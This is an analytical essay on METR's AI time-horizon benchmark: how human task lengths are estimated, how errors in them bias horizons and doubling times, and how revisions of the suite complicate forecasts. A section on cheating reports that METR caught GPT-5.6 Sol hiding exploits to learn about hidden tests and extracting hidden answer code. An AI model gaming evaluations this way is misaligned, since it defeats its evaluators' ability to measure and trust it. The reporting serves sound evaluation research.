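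A geometric mean gives slow attempts less influence than an ordinary average does. In its January note on limitations, METR estimates that ordinary averages would raise these times by about 25%.

METR employees timed the very short SWAA tasks in a web app that stopped the clock when the person chose an answer. The RE-Bench tasks keep their fixed length of eight hours.

Some tasks have no usable completion time because nobody attempted them or nobody succeeded. A researcher then estimates the length, sometimes after consulting an expert. The estimate can draw on how long people took when testing the task under looser conditions, and how long baseliners took on similar tasks. In the March 2025 suite, 21 of 169 tasks (12%) had estimated lengths. Fithian puts the share in TH1.1 at 29%, or about 66 tasks. If METR still has measured times for all the SWAA tasks, about 40% of the HCAST and RE-Bench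 tasks now have estimated lengths.

Task lengths also depend on whom METR times. METR says on its results page that its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would take, because baseliners know much less about a task's background than someone who does similar work every day. A two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could finish in two hours. The March 2025 paper tested the effect of this background knowledge on a small set of changes to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models' success rates were consistent with those predicted from the contractors' times, but lower than those predicted from the maintainers' times.

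### Why METR has timed so few long tasks

The enlarged suite, TH1.1, relies more on estimates for its long tasks than TH1 did. METR increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the number of these with human baselines fell from six to five. The share with baselines dropped from 43% to 16%.

Even those five tasks may not have measured lengths. The March 2025 paper lists six RE-Bench tasks with baselines, and TH1.1 has five RE-Bench tasks. These numbers match METR's counts of long tasks with baselines. METR does not name those tasks, but if they are the RE-Bench ones, every long task in the suite has either an estimated length or the fixed eight-hour length.

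Cost is part of the reason, though an eight-hour attempt costs far less than the $8,000 Lee calculated for a 160-hour one. Four people working eight hours on each of the 26 estimated tasks would need 832 hours, or about $42,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour. The baselines in the March 2025 paper took 2,529 hours in total.

That total is too low, because some of the tasks take much longer than eight hours and many attempts fail. People succeeded in 95% of their attempts at SWAA tasks, but METR could use only about 62% of the HCAST attempts. At that rate, four usable times would take six or seven attempts per task, or more than 1,300 hours for the 26 tasks. The rate is probably lower for the hardest tasks. If nobody succeeds at a task, METR has paid for the attempts and still has to estimate the completion time. It is also hard to find people who can spare several days for one task.

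In a reply under the forum critique *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, someone who had worked on the suite wished for baselines on every task, but expected that METR would change how it argues that models are safe before it got those baselines. In March 2026, Cotra similarly wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the human times for the long tasks were more often "guesstimated" than measured.

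### Lengthening every task, or only the long ones

An error that multiplies every task length by the same factor changes the horizons but not their doubling time. METR's formula depends on the task length t and the horizon h only through log h − log t, which stays the same when both double. If METR doubled the length of every task, each model's best-fitting curve would have the same slope and twice the horizon, so every model would move up the logarithmic chart by the same distance.

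Doubling the lengths of only the long tasks has a different effect. The made-up suite used above to explain the March correction has five tasks, which take people 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 minutes. The weak model has a horizon of 4 minutes and the strong one 64 minutes. Suppose developers released the models two years apart, and each model's success rate on each task stays the same when METR changes the lengths.

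| Task lengths | Weak model's horizon | Strong model's horizon | Doublings between them | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 min | 64 min | 4.0 | 183 days |
| All five doubled | 8 min | 128 min | 4.0 | 183 days |
| Only the 64- and 256-minute tasks doubled | 4.1 min | 110 min | 4.8 | 153 days |

In the last row, the weak model's horizon barely moves, because the model almost always fails the two long tasks whatever their length. The strong model's horizon rises by 72% rather than doubling, because the three shorter tasks keep their lengths and still influence the curve. The doubling time falls by a month, although neither model has changed.

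METR ran into a similar problem when it applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, whose task lengths come from annotators' estimates. Horizons on that benchmark doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own suite. METR suggested in its March 2025 paper that the annotators underestimated how long tasks take, especially the easiest ones. That would make the weaker models' estimated horizons too short and the measured growth too fast.

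METR argues that even an error that grows with task length would not change the long-run doubling time much, because its tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or about 13 doublings. If the estimates for the longest tasks were double the true times, they would add one doubling, or 8%. The argument is weaker for recent years. Time horizons on the new suite doubled only 5.9 times from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so one spurious doubling would be 17% of the total.

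### How large the errors are

In March 2026, METR estimated how far its task lengths are from the true ones. For baselines, it compared the times of different people who completed the same task and found that 80% of single-attempt times are within a factor of about three of the true length. For estimates, it used tasks whose length a researcher had guessed before anyone completed them, and found that 80% of the guesses are within a factor of about four.

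Averaging several people's times is more accurate than using one person's. If their errors are independent, the geometric mean of four attempts is within a factor of about 1.6 of the true length 80% of the time. Estimates are not averaged in this way. Their errors may also be larger for long tasks than METR's figure suggests, because METR could check only the estimates for tasks that somebody later completed.

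Barry, whom METR credits with this analysis, recalled a less favourable figure in a forum comment. Someone had told him that, for some tasks with both a baseline and an estimate, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the baselines. If the errors have the same bell-shaped pattern that METR assumed, 80% of estimates would be within a factor of about five of the true length, instead of four. METR's public data label each task as "baseline" or "estimate", so analysts can treat the two groups differently.

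Errors of this size probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are. Suppose a suite has 100 tasks that really take four hours and 10 that really take 16. If 80% of estimates are within a factor of four, about 10 of the four-hour tasks will get estimates above 16 hours, and so will about five of the 16-hour tasks. So two-thirds of the tasks estimated at over 16 hours would really take four. The same thing happens whenever long tasks are rarer than slightly shorter ones, as they are in METR's suite.

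A strong model that completes some tasks with overestimated human times gets too much credit, so its 50% horizon is too long. The 80% horizon tends to be too short for all models. If a task that takes four hours is estimated at one hour, a model that fails it appears to have failed a short task, which lowers the success rate the curve predicts for short tasks.

### METR's two tests of the long tasks

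METR cannot remove the errors, since it doesn't know the true lengths. In its March post it tried two ways of judging their effect.

The simpler test treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. METR chose eight hours because it had good reason to think several tasks really take at least that long. The cap lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10% to 15% and had less effect on older models and on 80% horizons. Some horizons stayed above eight hours, which METR took as a sign that they did not result from badly overestimated times for long tasks.

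The cap changes only estimates above eight hours, so a task that takes two hours but is estimated at six keeps its wrong length. Capping also lowers horizons when the original estimates were right, so part of the 10% to 15% drop may not be a correction. On the capped suite, any horizon above eight hours is an extrapolation, because no task is longer than that.

The other test, a statistical method called SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), works by making the errors worse. METR multiplied the task lengths by random errors like those it believed they already contained, and refitted the horizons. It did this 200 times for each of several amounts of added error, then fitted a curve to the results:

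horizon with added error = observed horizon × e^(kλ)

Here λ is the amount of added error, where 1 means as much error as the lengths already contain, and k measures how quickly the horizon grows with the error. Setting λ to −1 estimates the horizon if the lengths had no error. METR did not change the SWAA lengths, because it had timed those tasks differently and they hardly affect the horizons of strong models.

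METR repeated the procedure for Claude Opus 4.6 with several kinds of curve, four of which are shown in the table. The two figures of about 11 hours are calculated from METR's percentages.

| Curve | Horizon before | Horizon after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 38 min | −36% |
| Standard curve with success capped at 99.5% | about 11 h | 7 h 4 min | −37% |
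| Weibull curve, from survival analysis | about 11 h | 6 h 49 min | −39% |
| One slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | −6% |

The shared-slope estimate was hours below the other three before the adjustment, but all four were within about an hour of one another afterwards. Much of the disagreement between the curves may come from how errors in task lengths affect each one. All four calculations assume the same amount of error, so their agreement does not confirm a horizon of seven to eight hours.

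METR judged that removing the errors in its task lengths could cut Opus 4.6's standard horizon by 25% to 40%, but it could not rule out any cut from zero to 60%. The estimate is uncertain because METR can observe only the effect of adding error and has to extrapolate to the effect of removing it. When it added as much error as the lengths already contained, the horizon sometimes did not change and sometimes rose by 150%.

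The adjustment made no substantial difference to 50% horizons for models before Claude Opus 4.5, but it reduced the horizon for Opus 4.6 from the published 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. It would therefore lengthen the doubling time since the first GPT-4 from 138 to 151 days. The adjustment also raised 80% horizons, by perhaps 20%.

### Counting the failed attempts

METR's tests deal with overestimated task lengths, but leaving out failed attempts leads to underestimates. Suppose two people finish a task in two and four hours, and a third gives up after eight. METR would record 2.8 hours, the geometric mean of the two successful times. If the third person would have needed at least eight hours to finish, the geometric mean of all three times would be at least four hours.

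Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, can include failed attempts by recording the time of someone who fails after eight hours as "more than eight hours". METR acknowledges that this would raise its estimates of task length. It excluded failures because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's length. For example, someone who misreads the instructions and works on the wrong problem for eight hours reveals little about how long the right problem takes. METR also left failures out of its March tests because including them would have required a different statistical model.

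ErnestScribbler included them in the reanalysis of 29 November 2026, and horizons rose by 28% to 47%. The difference between the two increases is a fifth of a doubling, which fits the finding that no variation moved the doubling time by as much as 10%. ErnestScribbler's summary does not specify which version of METR's data the analysis used, so the percentages show the rough size of the effect but are not suitable for adjusting a particular TH1 or TH1.1 score.

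The reanalysis also allowed for uncertainty in the times from successful attempts and in the researchers' estimates, which METR's published intervals do not include. This made the intervals 14% wider, a small increase given that they often span a factor of four. The choice of tasks adds much more uncertainty than random errors in task lengths, which partly cancel.

Errors in human completion times do not cancel out when they all run in the same direction. Horizons moved by a factor of 2.3 in ErnestScribbler's test, which corresponds to timing a group of people who are all slower, or all faster, than typical baseliners by the usual difference between individuals. METR's own estimate of that difference implies a similar factor, about 2.2. By itself, such an error shifts all horizons together and does not change the trend.

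ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger baseliners may have worked on the harder tasks, which cannot be tested with the public data. If so, they finished those tasks faster than the people who did the easy tasks would have. Correcting for this would lengthen the time estimates for hard tasks, raise the horizons of recent models and shorten the doubling time. Overestimating the length of long tasks has the opposite effect, so the direction of the total error in the trend is uncertain. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to check.

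### Tasks between 2 and 30 minutes

Fithian found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI regardless of length, so even accurate human times would be a poor guide to difficulty in that range.

Errors in the task lengths could explain some of this, since random errors blur any relationship and Fithian assumes that METR measured the human times well. They probably don't explain all of it. METR found no clear sign that the proportional errors vary with task length, so they should blur the relationship at other lengths too.

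Adding or removing tasks in this range can therefore move a weak model's horizon a long way. Suppose a model's true success rate falls only from 55% on two-minute tasks to 45% on 30-minute ones, reaching 50% at about eight minutes. If METR adds slightly harder tasks that lower the rate by five percentage points throughout the range, the 50% point moves from eight minutes to two. On METR's own curve, the 50% point would move by a fifth at most if the slope is 1, because the curve assumes a steady rise in difficulty and also has to fit the tasks outside the range. This makes METR's horizons more stable but describes the tasks in this range less accurately. Strong models pass most of these tasks, so their 50% horizons depend much less on which ones METR includes.

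Fithian also calculated an ability score for each AI without converting difficulty back into human time. After rescaling, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), and more closely than the horizons from Fithian's flexible curve did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how AI ability has grown even where its labels in minutes are misleading. In the horizons from the flexible curve, a rise from four minutes to 15 brings a much smaller gain in success rates, at every task length, than other rises do.

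A straight-line fit cannot show a flat stretch like this, so Fithian recommends plotting each task's difficulty against its human time whenever a benchmark is extended to longer tasks. The tasks METR added in November 2026 are an obvious case for that check. Kinniment and colleagues cover their timing and difficulty in an appendix.

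## November 2026: the Time Horizon 2 tasks

On 20 November 2026 METR added the TH2 tasks to its suite and published its first new horizons in six months. The longest of the older tasks took people about 30 hours, too short to measure the strongest models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times behind these figures are estimates. METR also gave models a few tasks that call for judgment, such as designing a useful test of AI systems, and the models did poorly.

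### Longer tasks with mostly estimated times

According to Newsroom America, the update adds tasks that METR expects to take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. METR still needs the older, shorter tasks to determine the upper part of each model's curve.

Writing a very long task is harder than collecting many short ones. METR requires a task to be a coherent piece of work that people cannot easily split up. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people (or copies of a model) could solve them in parallel. Its typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes a new problem, so later steps make sense only to someone who did the earlier ones.

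METR had said in January that it was working on adding more long tasks. Timing four people on each of 20 forty-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than all the baselines behind the March 2025 suite took together. This is probably why METR mostly relied on estimates of how long the tasks take people, as it already had for the longest of the older tasks.

Random errors in the estimates partly cancel, but an error shared by all the longest tasks would not, and it would affect the newest models most. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons double 3.3 times in a year. Suppose overestimated task lengths made this year's best horizon twice as long as it should be and left last year's unchanged. Horizons would then have truly doubled only 2.3 times, for a doubling time of 5.1 months. If underestimated lengths instead made this year's best horizon half as long as it should be, the true doubling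 time would be 2.8 months.

The longer tasks could also reduce the inflation that METR found in March in the 50% horizons of models near the upper end of the suite's range. With tasks far longer than 30 hours in the suite, Claude Opus 4.6 is no longer near the upper end, though the newest models may still be.

The plot of difficulty against human time that Fithian recommends is one way to check METR's estimates. If the estimates are sound and difficulty keeps rising with human time, a 100-hour task should be clearly harder for models than a 40-hour one. If the plot levels off instead, METR may have overestimated how long the longest tasks take people, or extra human time may stop making tasks harder for AI beyond some length. Distinguishing these explanations would require measured human times for at least some of the tasks where the plot is flat. Kinniment and colleagues include an appendix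 on diagnostics for the new horizons.

### What longer tasks can show about older models

Running the weakest models on the new tasks would be almost pointless. The first GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, so if the slope of its curve is 1, it has about one chance in 700 of completing a 40-hour task.

Claude Opus 4.6 is a better candidate because longer tasks could help METR decide between its standard curve for the model and the one with a shared slope. The relative gap between the two curves keeps growing beyond 30 hours.

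| Task length | Opus 4.6, own slope | Opus 4.6, shared slope |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 33% | 21% |
| 100 hours | 22% | 11% |

On 20 tasks of 100 hours each, the standard curve predicts 4.4 successes and the other curve predicts 2.2. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. METR would need about 50 such tasks for the difference, then 5.5 successes, to be roughly twice the chance variation. A modest number of new long tasks can therefore show that a model's horizon has passed the old ceiling without determining its exact length.

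The press accounts report a new horizon only for GPT-6 Astra. The comparison figures, about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, come from the older suite.

### GPT-6 Astra's working week

Forty hours is about 3.3 times the horizon of Opus 4.6, 2.5 times the 16 hours at which METR stopped trusting the old suite, and longer than any task in that suite. GPT-6 Astra's score therefore depends on the new tasks as no earlier model's did.

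The figure is close to the existing trend. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in early April. If the longest horizon was 16 hours then and doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached 40 hours around the end of August. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. This is only a rough check, because METR's interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. That range includes 40 hours, so the two scores alone do not establish that GPT-6 Astra is better at long tasks.

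METR's first forecast, in the March 2025 paper, started from o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024. It would have put a working-week horizon, 5.9 doublings away, in mid-2028. GPT-6 Astra reached that horizon 21 months after o1's release. That is one doubling every three and a half months, although the calculation compares a score from the first suite with one from the enlarged suite.

The working-week horizon is presumably at METR's usual 50% reliability. The horizon at 80% is much shorter. If GPT-6 Astra's curve has a slope of about 0.8, like Mythos Preview's, a 50% horizon of 40 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about seven hours.

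### The 3.6-month doubling time

A doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is tenfold growth a year. In January METR's own estimates of the doubling time on the TH1.1 suite were 6.5 months for all models since 2019, 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024. The new figure lies between the last two.

Faisal does not give the period that the 110-day doubling time covers, so it is unclear whether it indicates a speedup. The doubling time has become 16% shorter since January if the line starts in 2023, but about a quarter longer if it starts in 2024. Even in the first case the evidence for a change is weak, because 110 days falls within METR's January interval of 107 to 161 days for models since 2023.

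Faisal makes the same mistake as Newsroom America, comparing the 3.6-month doubling time with a doubling "roughly every four months" for the original chart. This wrongly suggests a slight acceleration since the first results.

Faisal says growth is still exponential on the enlarged suite, which is evidence against interpreting the flat end of the old chart in 2026 as a slowdown.

### Cheating on automatically scored tasks

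Long tasks do not solve every problem METR had with the strongest models it tested. In June, METR (2026) published a summary of its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It had begun to measure the model on the TH1.1 suite, but found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids.

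GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests used to score its final answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR believes that a scaffold's prompts can also affect how often a model cheats, so a cheating rate, like a time horizon, applies to a model together with its setup.

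To see how much the treatment can matter, suppose a model passes 40% of its attempts at 16-hour tasks honestly, passes 20% by cheating and fails the other 40%. For each treatment, the table shows where a curve with a slope of 0.8 through the resulting success rate would cross 50%.

| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Success rate at 16 hours | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 60% | 27 hours |
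| Leave them out | 50% | 16 hours |
| Count them as failures | 40% | 10 hours |

The longest horizon is 2.8 times the shortest, a difference of about five months of progress at the new doubling time. An attempt that reviewers miss has the same effect as one they decide to count as a pass. None of the three treatments gives the success rate the model would have had if it had tried to solve the tasks honestly, since it might have solved some of them.

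METR ran these tests under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. The findings are unfavourable to OpenAI, so the approval probably did not soften them much, but outsiders cannot see what METR left out.

This kind of exploit is harder to use when a staff member reads and scores the result, because the model has no hidden test program to inspect. But the score then depends on that person's judgment, as it did for the open-ended work in the November update.

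### Judgment tasks and the time scale

METR chose these tasks for their relevance to automating AI research. Earlier in November, according to Newsroom America, it had released a heavily redacted study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Research involves coding and running experiments, which a program can often check, but also choosing which experiments are worth running.

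In one task, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models have improved at the design task. A year earlier, METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar", but Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, reached "borderline above the bar". METR's staff still found none of the designs useful, so the bar is evidently lower than what METR would need for its own research.

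Neither task fits naturally on a scale of human working time, partly because more hours do not reliably produce a better answer. A person may need only a few minutes to score a philosophical argument and still score it badly. Giving a model 100 arguments to score would not make this a long task under METR's rule about work that people can split up. Designing an evaluation does take time, but it has no natural finishing point because the designer can always keep improving it.

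METR could give people a fixed time for evaluation design, as it did for the RE-Bench problems, but the task's length would then be the time METR chose to allow, which would be a poor measure of how hard the task is.

A set of tasks that every model fails also causes a problem for the fit, because the best-fitting horizon for a model that never succeeds shrinks towards zero whatever human times the tasks have. Mixing such tasks into a larger suite gives a finite horizon, but its value depends on the mixture. For example, suppose a model passes half of its attempts at a set of 40-hour tasks. Adding a quarter as many judgment tasks, also rated at 40 hours and all failed, lowers its success rate at that length to 40%. With a slope of 0.8, the implied horizon falls from 40 hours to 24. Nobody knows what proportion of judgment tasks would be right.

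Labels such as "borderline above the bar" avoid these problems, but they cannot be used to calculate a doubling time because they rank models without showing how far apart they are. There are also few judgment tasks, which makes it hard to predict how quickly models will improve on them. Matt Putz, a METR researcher who worked on the update, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish.

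Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at UC Berkeley, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He thinks a fuller understanding needs much more work. The way developers train models is one reason to expect the shortfall. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for success. This works best where a program can check the answer, and METR scores most of its suite that way. A chart of automatically scored tasks may therefore track progress on the kind of work that training improves most.

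METR had found signs of this before the November update. Agents did worse on messier tasks in the March 2025 paper, and in later work their performance fell substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring.

### The gap with work inside AI companies

Two days before METR's release, OpenAI published figures showing that its models perform worse on tasks its employees assign them than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. MIT Technology Review noted that people disagree about how to interpret the difference.

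Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes it as evidence that popular forecasts are far too optimistic. Naam compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart using ECI, Epoch AI's index of many benchmark scores. At 80% reliability, the internal horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizons were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

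Those horizons were extrapolated, not measured on TH2, so the comparison does not directly test METR's new results. They are still close to the seven hours that a working-week horizon would imply at 80%. Naam's strongest ratios, 111 for OpenAI and 114 for Google, are for a different target, the original version of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research.

Part of the gap may come from differences in how well the human workers know the project. METR's human times are for people new to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers in METR's small 2025 test. If the internal figures are based on employees who already know the work, adjusting for this difference alone could reduce OpenAI's ratio from 33 to between about 2 and 7. Work inside a company is also less tidy than METR's tasks, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude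 across all economically valuable work.

A fixed difference of this kind would not change the growth rate, but Naam argues that the growth rates differ too. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% reliability grew much more slowly than the extrapolations from METR's chart. Four months is a short period, and OpenAI's employees may have assigned harder work as the models improved, which would lower the internal figure. If the slower growth continues on a fixed set of internal tasks, the 3.6-month doubling time would describe progress only on checkable tasks.

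## Comparing claims made on different versions of the suite

METR's March 2025 estimate of a seven-month doubling time and its November 2026 estimate of 3.6 months cover different models, periods and tasks. Comparing them requires working out how much of the gap comes from faster progress and how much from METR's revisions.

| Revision | Past scores that changed | Direction | Effect on the doubling time |
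|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026: suite grows from 170 to 228 tasks | 14 of 33 models | Two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%; five models from 2025 rose by 7% to 55% | 21% shorter since 2023, unchanged since 2019 |
| January 2026: Vivaria to Inspect | Most of the same 14 models | Mixed, from −35% to +34% in METR's five-model test | Small, though METR gives no separate figure |
| March 2026: fitting error corrected | All models | Strong models' 50% horizons fell, weak models' rose | Probably about 5% longer |
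| May 2026: notice that scores above 16 hours are unreliable | None | None | Trend line leaves out models above 16 hours |
| November 2026: TH2 tasks added | None in the press accounts | Unknown | 3.6 months, with no stated start date |

The March correction changed every model's score, but the new tasks changed the recent trend about four times as much, even though they affected far fewer models' scores. They lowered the oldest of those scores and raised the newest.

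### Tenfold growth a year

Soon after METR released TH1.1, some readers concluded that time horizons were now growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. They had compared doubling times of three to four months on the new suite with METR's original estimate of seven months. Between the two estimates, METR had scored many new models and rescored some old ones, and the readers had moved the start of the trend line from 2019 to 2024 or later.

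The original scores already supported the claim. On the old suite, the horizons of models released since 2024 grew about tenfold a year, compared with about 17-fold on the new suite. The table gives the yearly growth in horizon between pairs of models scored on both suites, to show which part of the trend the rescoring changed.

| From | To | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4o (May 2024) | 1.6 times | 1.4 times |
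| GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 10 times | 24 times |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 9 times | 9 times |

Growth during 2025 was about ninefold a year on either suite, so that part of the claim came from new models. The rescoring mostly raised the growth rate for 2024, because GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 5 while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's barely changed. Rates calculated from two scores are rough. Using the 6 minutes METR measured for GPT-4o on Vivaria, instead of the 5 it measured on Inspect, would lower the 24-fold annual rate to 19-fold.

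In August 2025, shortly after GPT-5 came out, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put that year's doubling time for the time horizon at about 135 days, or 6.5-fold growth a year, and judged progress somewhat but not much faster than before. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored twice as high as GPT-5 on the old suite, which implied that the horizon had grown at a rate of 12-fold a year between the two models. On the new suite, that rate was less than fourfold a year.

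Epoch AI looked for a speedup on four measures: METR's TH1.1 horizons, its own index (ECI), a set of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Progress had sped up on all of them except WeirdML, and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI cautions that the three measures with a speedup concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a change there.

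The agreement between METR's horizons and the ECI may be weaker evidence than it looks, because Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, suggests that both could share the same distortion. METR's suite combines single-step SWAA tasks with HCAST tasks that need many successive steps. If a model's success on each step rises a little, its success on a ten-step task rises a lot, so the same gain in ability should raise the HCAST score faster than the SWAA score. Steady progress would then look like a speedup as models moved from SWAA to HCAST. The ECI could show a similar bend, because many harder reasoning benchmarks were added to it in 2024. Comparing TH1 with TH1.1 cannot test this explanation, since both suites combine SWAA and HCAST tasks.

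Rescoring has also changed forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. One forecaster's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group lists the switch to TH1.1 as one reason and the scores of new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, as another. Rerunning the forecast with only the rescored old models, then adding the new ones, would separate the two effects.

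### The 24-hour forecast

Ajeya Cotra's forecast of 14 January 2026 has a similar problem, because METR changed the scale after Cotra made it. The forecast gave a median of 24 hours for the end of the year and a 20% chance of a figure above about 40 hours. Cotra later explained on Planned Obsolescence that horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours. Cotra raised this to 24 in case recent progress was faster.

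METR released TH1.1 two weeks later. Extending METR's trend since 2023 from Claude Opus 4.5's score to 31 December gives a horizon of 26 hours on the old suite and 45 hours on the new one. About four-fifths of the difference (on a logarithmic scale) comes from the shorter doubling time, and the rest from Opus 4.5's higher score. The change of suite alone would therefore have raised this forecast by 70% between the middle and end of January.

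The verdict on the forecast also depends on the version. The table uses scores that METR had published by early December.

| Suite used to settle the forecast | Longest 50% horizon | Verdict on the 24-hour median |
|---|---|---|
| TH1 | 4 h 49 min (Claude Opus 4.5) | Far too high, but METR scored no 2026 models on it |
| TH1.1 after the March correction | "At least 16 hours" (early Claude Mythos Preview) | Unsettled |
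| Suite with the TH2 tasks | About 40 hours (GPT-6 Astra) | Too low |

The second row remains unsettled because 24 hours is well inside METR's interval for Mythos Preview. The median would look too high if compared only with METR's point estimate of 17.4 hours.

The November figure is the natural one to use because the forecast was about the longest horizon METR reports. But that makes the outcome depend partly on whether METR managed to write longer tasks in time. In March, Cotra doubted that METR's staff could write new software tasks able to measure the best agents through the end of the year, but guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours if they could. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of one working week is well short of that, so the March guess now looks too high, while the January forecast looks too low. At METR's November doubling time, a 40-hour horizon in September would reach 100 hours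 in about February 2027.

METR could also change the scale. Cotra describes a colleague's proposal to rate each task by the calendar time a large team would need, because a project that would take one person a year can often be split into parts that others can do at the same time. Team times would be much shorter than solo times for some tasks and about the same for others, so converting old horizons into new ones would require going back to the individual tasks.

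Economists have long had to judge forecasts of figures that change after publication. The US government first estimates a quarter's economic output about a month after the quarter ends, then revises the estimate several times. *A Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* (2001), by Dean Croushore and Tom Stark, describes a collection of snapshots, called vintages, of US economic data as they stood at successive dates back to 1965. With vintages, researchers can test a forecasting method on the numbers available when the forecast was made, and can specify which release they are judging the forecast against. Croushore and Stark later repeated some well-known economic studies on different vintages and found that some of the conclusions changed.

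METR keeps both the TH1 and TH1.1 charts on its results page and dates each update. However, it labels scores from both before and after the March correction TH1.1, so a claim that cites only the version could refer to either score.

The comparison with economic output fits some of METR's revisions better than others. Most revisions to quarterly economic output use more complete records to estimate the same quantity. The March correction is similar, because the tasks and results stayed the same. New tasks change the quantity being estimated, which is closer to replacing the goods in a price index.

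### Joining two versions

Some scales are easy to convert. Lewis mentions that GPT-5's score on Epoch AI's index went from 2.7 to 150 because Epoch AI changed the scale's zero point and units. One formula converts every old score exactly, and the relative gaps between models stay the same.

No such formula connects TH1 with TH1.1. Seven models have both scores in METR's January table, and the ratio of the new score to the old runs from 0.42 for the November 2023 GPT-4 to 1.55 for GPT-5. The ratios average close to 1, but their geometric mean is 0.96 and their arithmetic mean is 1.04, so even the direction of the average change depends on which mean is used.

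Multiplying every old score by 0.96 would not change the doubling time, but comparing the converted scores with new ones could reverse the order of models. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 173 minutes on the old suite, ahead of GPT-5's 138. Its converted horizon is 166 minutes, well below GPT-5's new score of 214.

A formula with two numbers works better. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the seven pairs of scores gives

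new horizon ≈ 0.35 × (old horizon)^1.26

with both horizons in minutes. Horizons of about an hour stay the same, shorter ones shrink and longer ones grow. One doubling on the old suite becomes 1.26 doublings on the new suite, which shortens any doubling time by 21%, the same as the fall METR found for models since 2023.

The formula still predicts individual models' scores poorly. It gives 439 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, whose new score is 320, and 5.1 minutes for the November 2023 GPT-4, whose new score is 3.6. It fails outside the range of the seven models. It would cut GPT-2's horizon from 2.4 seconds to less than 0.4, although METR neither added nor removed any of the very short tasks that score is based on.

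Another method comes from price indexes. When statisticians replace an index's basket of goods, they price the old and new baskets in the same month and use the ratio to put both series on one scale, so that growth is measured with the old basket before that month and the new one after it. For time horizons, the same method takes a model scored on both versions of the suite and multiplies older models' scores by the ratio of its new score to its old one. The table converts the March 2023 GPT-4's score this way, then gives the doubling time from that score to Claude Opus 4.5's new score of 320 minutes.

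| Model used as the link | New score ÷ old score | GPT-4 (March 2023), converted | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 0.42 | 2.3 min | 138 days |
| Average of all seven models | 0.96 | 5.2 min | 166 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.11 | 6.0 min | 172 days |
| GPT-5 | 1.55 | 8.4 min | 188 days |
| No link (METR's new score for GPT-4) | | 3.5 min | 151 days |

The choice of link between the old and new suites changes the doubling time by 50 days. Linking at Claude Opus 4.5, the newest model with scores on both suites, is closest to what a price statistician would do. It preserves the published history, but it also reproduces the old suite's rate and so leaves out the change in slope that the new tasks revealed.

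METR's stitched trend uses the old scores of the three early GPT models without converting them, which amounts to assuming a ratio of 1 for each. That assumption would be bad for GPT-4.

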